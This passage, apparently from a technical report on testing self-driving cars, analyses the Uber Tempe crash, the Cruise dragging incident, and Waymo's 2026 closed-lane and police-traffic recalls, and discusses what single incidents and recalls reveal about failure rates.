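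Uber added the one-second wait to keep false alarms from causing hard braking, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, more than the 7 that Uber allowed its software to use. Braking at 7 straight away would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first used the label "bicycle", braking at 4 would have been enough to stop.

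The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment among the contributing factors. People cross roads away from crossings every night, so Uber could easily have foreseen the situation and staged it with a dummy. The test would have had to include the car's own perception software, because tests that bypass perception, like those of Autoware, would not have revealed the changing labels.

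Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### After the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

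Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but was the wrong response with a person under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and checked before driving on.

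Any developer who programs a car to move after a collision should consider that a person may be under the car. Few testers would have thought of one car throwing a pedestrian in front of another, but a person can end up under a car in simpler ways.

Most of the tests described so far would have ended too early to catch this. Adaptive stress testing stops at the collision, and Autoware's laps of the simulated Mcity did too. Running the simulation longer may not help if the simulator models the aftermath of a collision badly, as one did when it threw vehicles into the air. Engineers could instead test the decision separately, by giving the software sensor data from a collision with a dummy low on the ground and checking that the car stays where it is.

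Crash statistics would not have shown the worst part of the Cruise crash, the car dragging a pedestrian, because they count one injury crash whether or not the car moves afterwards. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and later admitted that it had filed a false report. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

### Waymo and closed roads

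Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe a later recall report, 26E-086.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
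| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and returns to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
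| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo confirms a pause in its other freeway markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs saying the ramps were closed. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car arrived. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and operations staff handled closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to theirs.

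NHTSA says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 10 to passing close to a merging lorry and 5 to crossing a line of cones (invented numbers). It will then cross the line to avoid the lorry, even if it has recognised the cones. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began as the lanes were merging, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

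Testers could use cones on an empty road to find out whether a car fails to recognise them, but they would need cones and another hazard in the same run to find out whether it prioritises hazards wrongly. Both hazards are familiar on freeways, so the combination would have been an unknown unsafe scenario made of known parts. It was also foreseeable, because drivers often have to merge where road works close a lane.

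The June recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could drive on freeways without a human. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It had updated every driverless car by 29 June, but the entries that led to the next recall began about three months later.

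Some of the autumn failures may have had new causes, since the November recall also covered Waymo's sixth-generation system. But after each of the earlier fixes, in April and June, Waymo let its cars back onto freeways and they entered closed lanes again. Its checks evidently didn't include enough different closures. Handling one arrangement of signs and cones was not enough evidence that a car would handle the next. Liu and colleagues' assumption about neighbouring cases has the same weakness.

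### The update of 6 November

The update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three cars drove into another closed lane, so the update hadn't removed the problem.

It is harder to tell whether the update helped at all. The eight earlier entries came in 37 days. At that rate, Waymo should have expected about 0.65 entries in the next three days. Three cars went in, but all on the same day and perhaps at the same closure, so they are better treated as one event. The old rate gives a nearly 50% chance of at least one entry in three days. Treating the three entries as independent might suggest that the update made things worse, because three or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

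Three days without an entry would have been just as uninformative. By the $3/p$ rule, Waymo would have needed about 14 such days, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. If the eight entries were clustered, it would have needed longer.

Entries are likely to cluster in a fleet, because the cars run much the same software and one bad arrangement of cones can cause the same mistake in car after car. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days. A rate estimated from 13 independent events would have a relative error of about 28%, compared with 58% for three.

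### The ban and the November recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from freeways two days after the last three entries into construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police vehicles during a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective action. The ban covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for public service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

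Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The police might do this so that a crew can clear debris further along. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past, and then an officer blocked it. There are no signs or road markings to show drivers what to do in a traffic break, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police car without knowing what one was.

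News accounts disagree about some of the details:

- **The date of the Burlingame entries.** Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, whereas the last three entries in the recall were on 9 November. The Burlingame cars may be among the earlier eight, or one of the dates may be wrong.
- **The size of the November recalls.** Rivers gives 4,488 cars, apparently for each recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a news report of 3,871, but that is the figure from June, when the recall left out the sixth-generation system.
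- **The start of the national pause.** Hogan gives 18 November, but Paoletto had already reported it the day before.

Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. By 30 November Waymo had no permanent remedy for the closed lanes and had instead excluded freeways from its cars' operating domain.

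The other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer, and there was then a collision. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably moved off once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

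Officers often direct traffic when signals fail, and at a busy junction a bus could easily block the car's view of one. A test would need an officer signalling the car to stop and something that hides the officer for a few seconds. If the officer stayed in view throughout, the car might well pass the test.

### Routine improvement or a failure to learn

Waymo presents the recalls as routine. In June, a spokesperson told ABC7 Los Angeles that the company had found "an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November, Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving.

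In the US, a recall is the formal way to report and correct a safety defect, even if the correction is a software update that owners never notice. Waymo filed these recalls voluntarily, reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes in October and November, and twice took its cars off freeways while it looked for causes. It also has a low rate of injury crashes on city streets, though that rate leaves out freeways.

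But recalls are routine improvement only if the fixes work, and that is in doubt for school buses as well as closed lanes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix.

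That majority shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless, since Waymo's cars drove many more miles after it than before and people may have become more likely to report incidents. Waymo's description therefore seems fair about how it files recalls, but too generous about how it checked the closed-lane and school-bus fixes before relying on them.

### Failures that count as passes

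Most of the cars in these recalls would have passed a test that checked only for collisions but failed one that applied the rule given in the table.

| Failure | Reported collision | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | Yes | Don't hit anyone |
| Dragging in San Francisco | Yes, before the failure | Don't move if somebody may be under the car |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | No | Stay out of lanes closed by cones |
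| Police traffic break | No | Stay behind the police car |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes | Stay stopped until the officer signals to go |
| School bus | No | Stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and withdraws its stop arm |

Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

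LawBreaker already uses such rules in tests, as do Innes and Ramamoorthy's monitors. But someone has to write each rule, and rules for police gestures are hard to write because officers improvise. A tester could ask several experienced drivers to watch each recording and judge the car's response, though this would be far too slow for millions of runs.

A test's length also matters. The Cruise taxi, the cars at the school buses and probably the car at the officer's junction all stopped as they should have, then moved again too soon. A test with a stopped school bus might miss this mistake if it ended as early as Liu and colleagues' scripted cases do.

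### What one incident can establish

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible, and a good recording can show why it happened. An incident can also disprove a general claim, such as that a fix has solved a problem. Engineers can then turn the incident into a logical scenario by setting ranges for its conditions. For a road closure marked by cones, these could include the spacing of the cones, the length of the closure and the position of other traffic. Engineers can then test the new software on cases between and beyond those that failed.

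One incident says very little about how often the failure happens. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver when one of them dragged the woman in San Francisco. If $x$ is the number of such events that Cruise should have expected over that distance, the ends of the 95% interval for $x$ solve

$$1-e^{-x}=0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-x}(1+x)=0.025$$

which gives about 0.025 and 5.6. The true rate could therefore be anything from one in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million, a 220-fold range. Cruise itself estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would recur every 10 to 100 million miles, which lies within that range but is still very wide.

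Even this calculation is too simple, because people choose to examine a company after something has gone wrong. If ten companies each drove 5 million miles and only one had such a crash, the combined rate would be one in 50 million miles. Looking only at the company that had the crash would make such crashes seem ten times as common.

The failure rate for closed lanes is unknown without the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If the cars encountered 1,000 closures in 2026, the 24 known entries would mean a failure rate of 2.4%, but if they encountered 100,000, it would be 0.024%. Waymo could estimate that number from its recordings. The count of 24 is also a minimum, because the June recall mentions "other events" without describing them.

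Recalls give a similarly incomplete picture of coverage. Each one identifies a kind of situation that the company's tests missed or covered too thinly. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls over school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes and police gestures, so new kinds of failure were evidently still turning up after more than 200 million driverless miles. But somebody has to notice a failure before it can lead to a recall. If an empty car drives through a closed lane at night and no worker or police officer sees it, Waymo will find out only if its event mining flags the recording.
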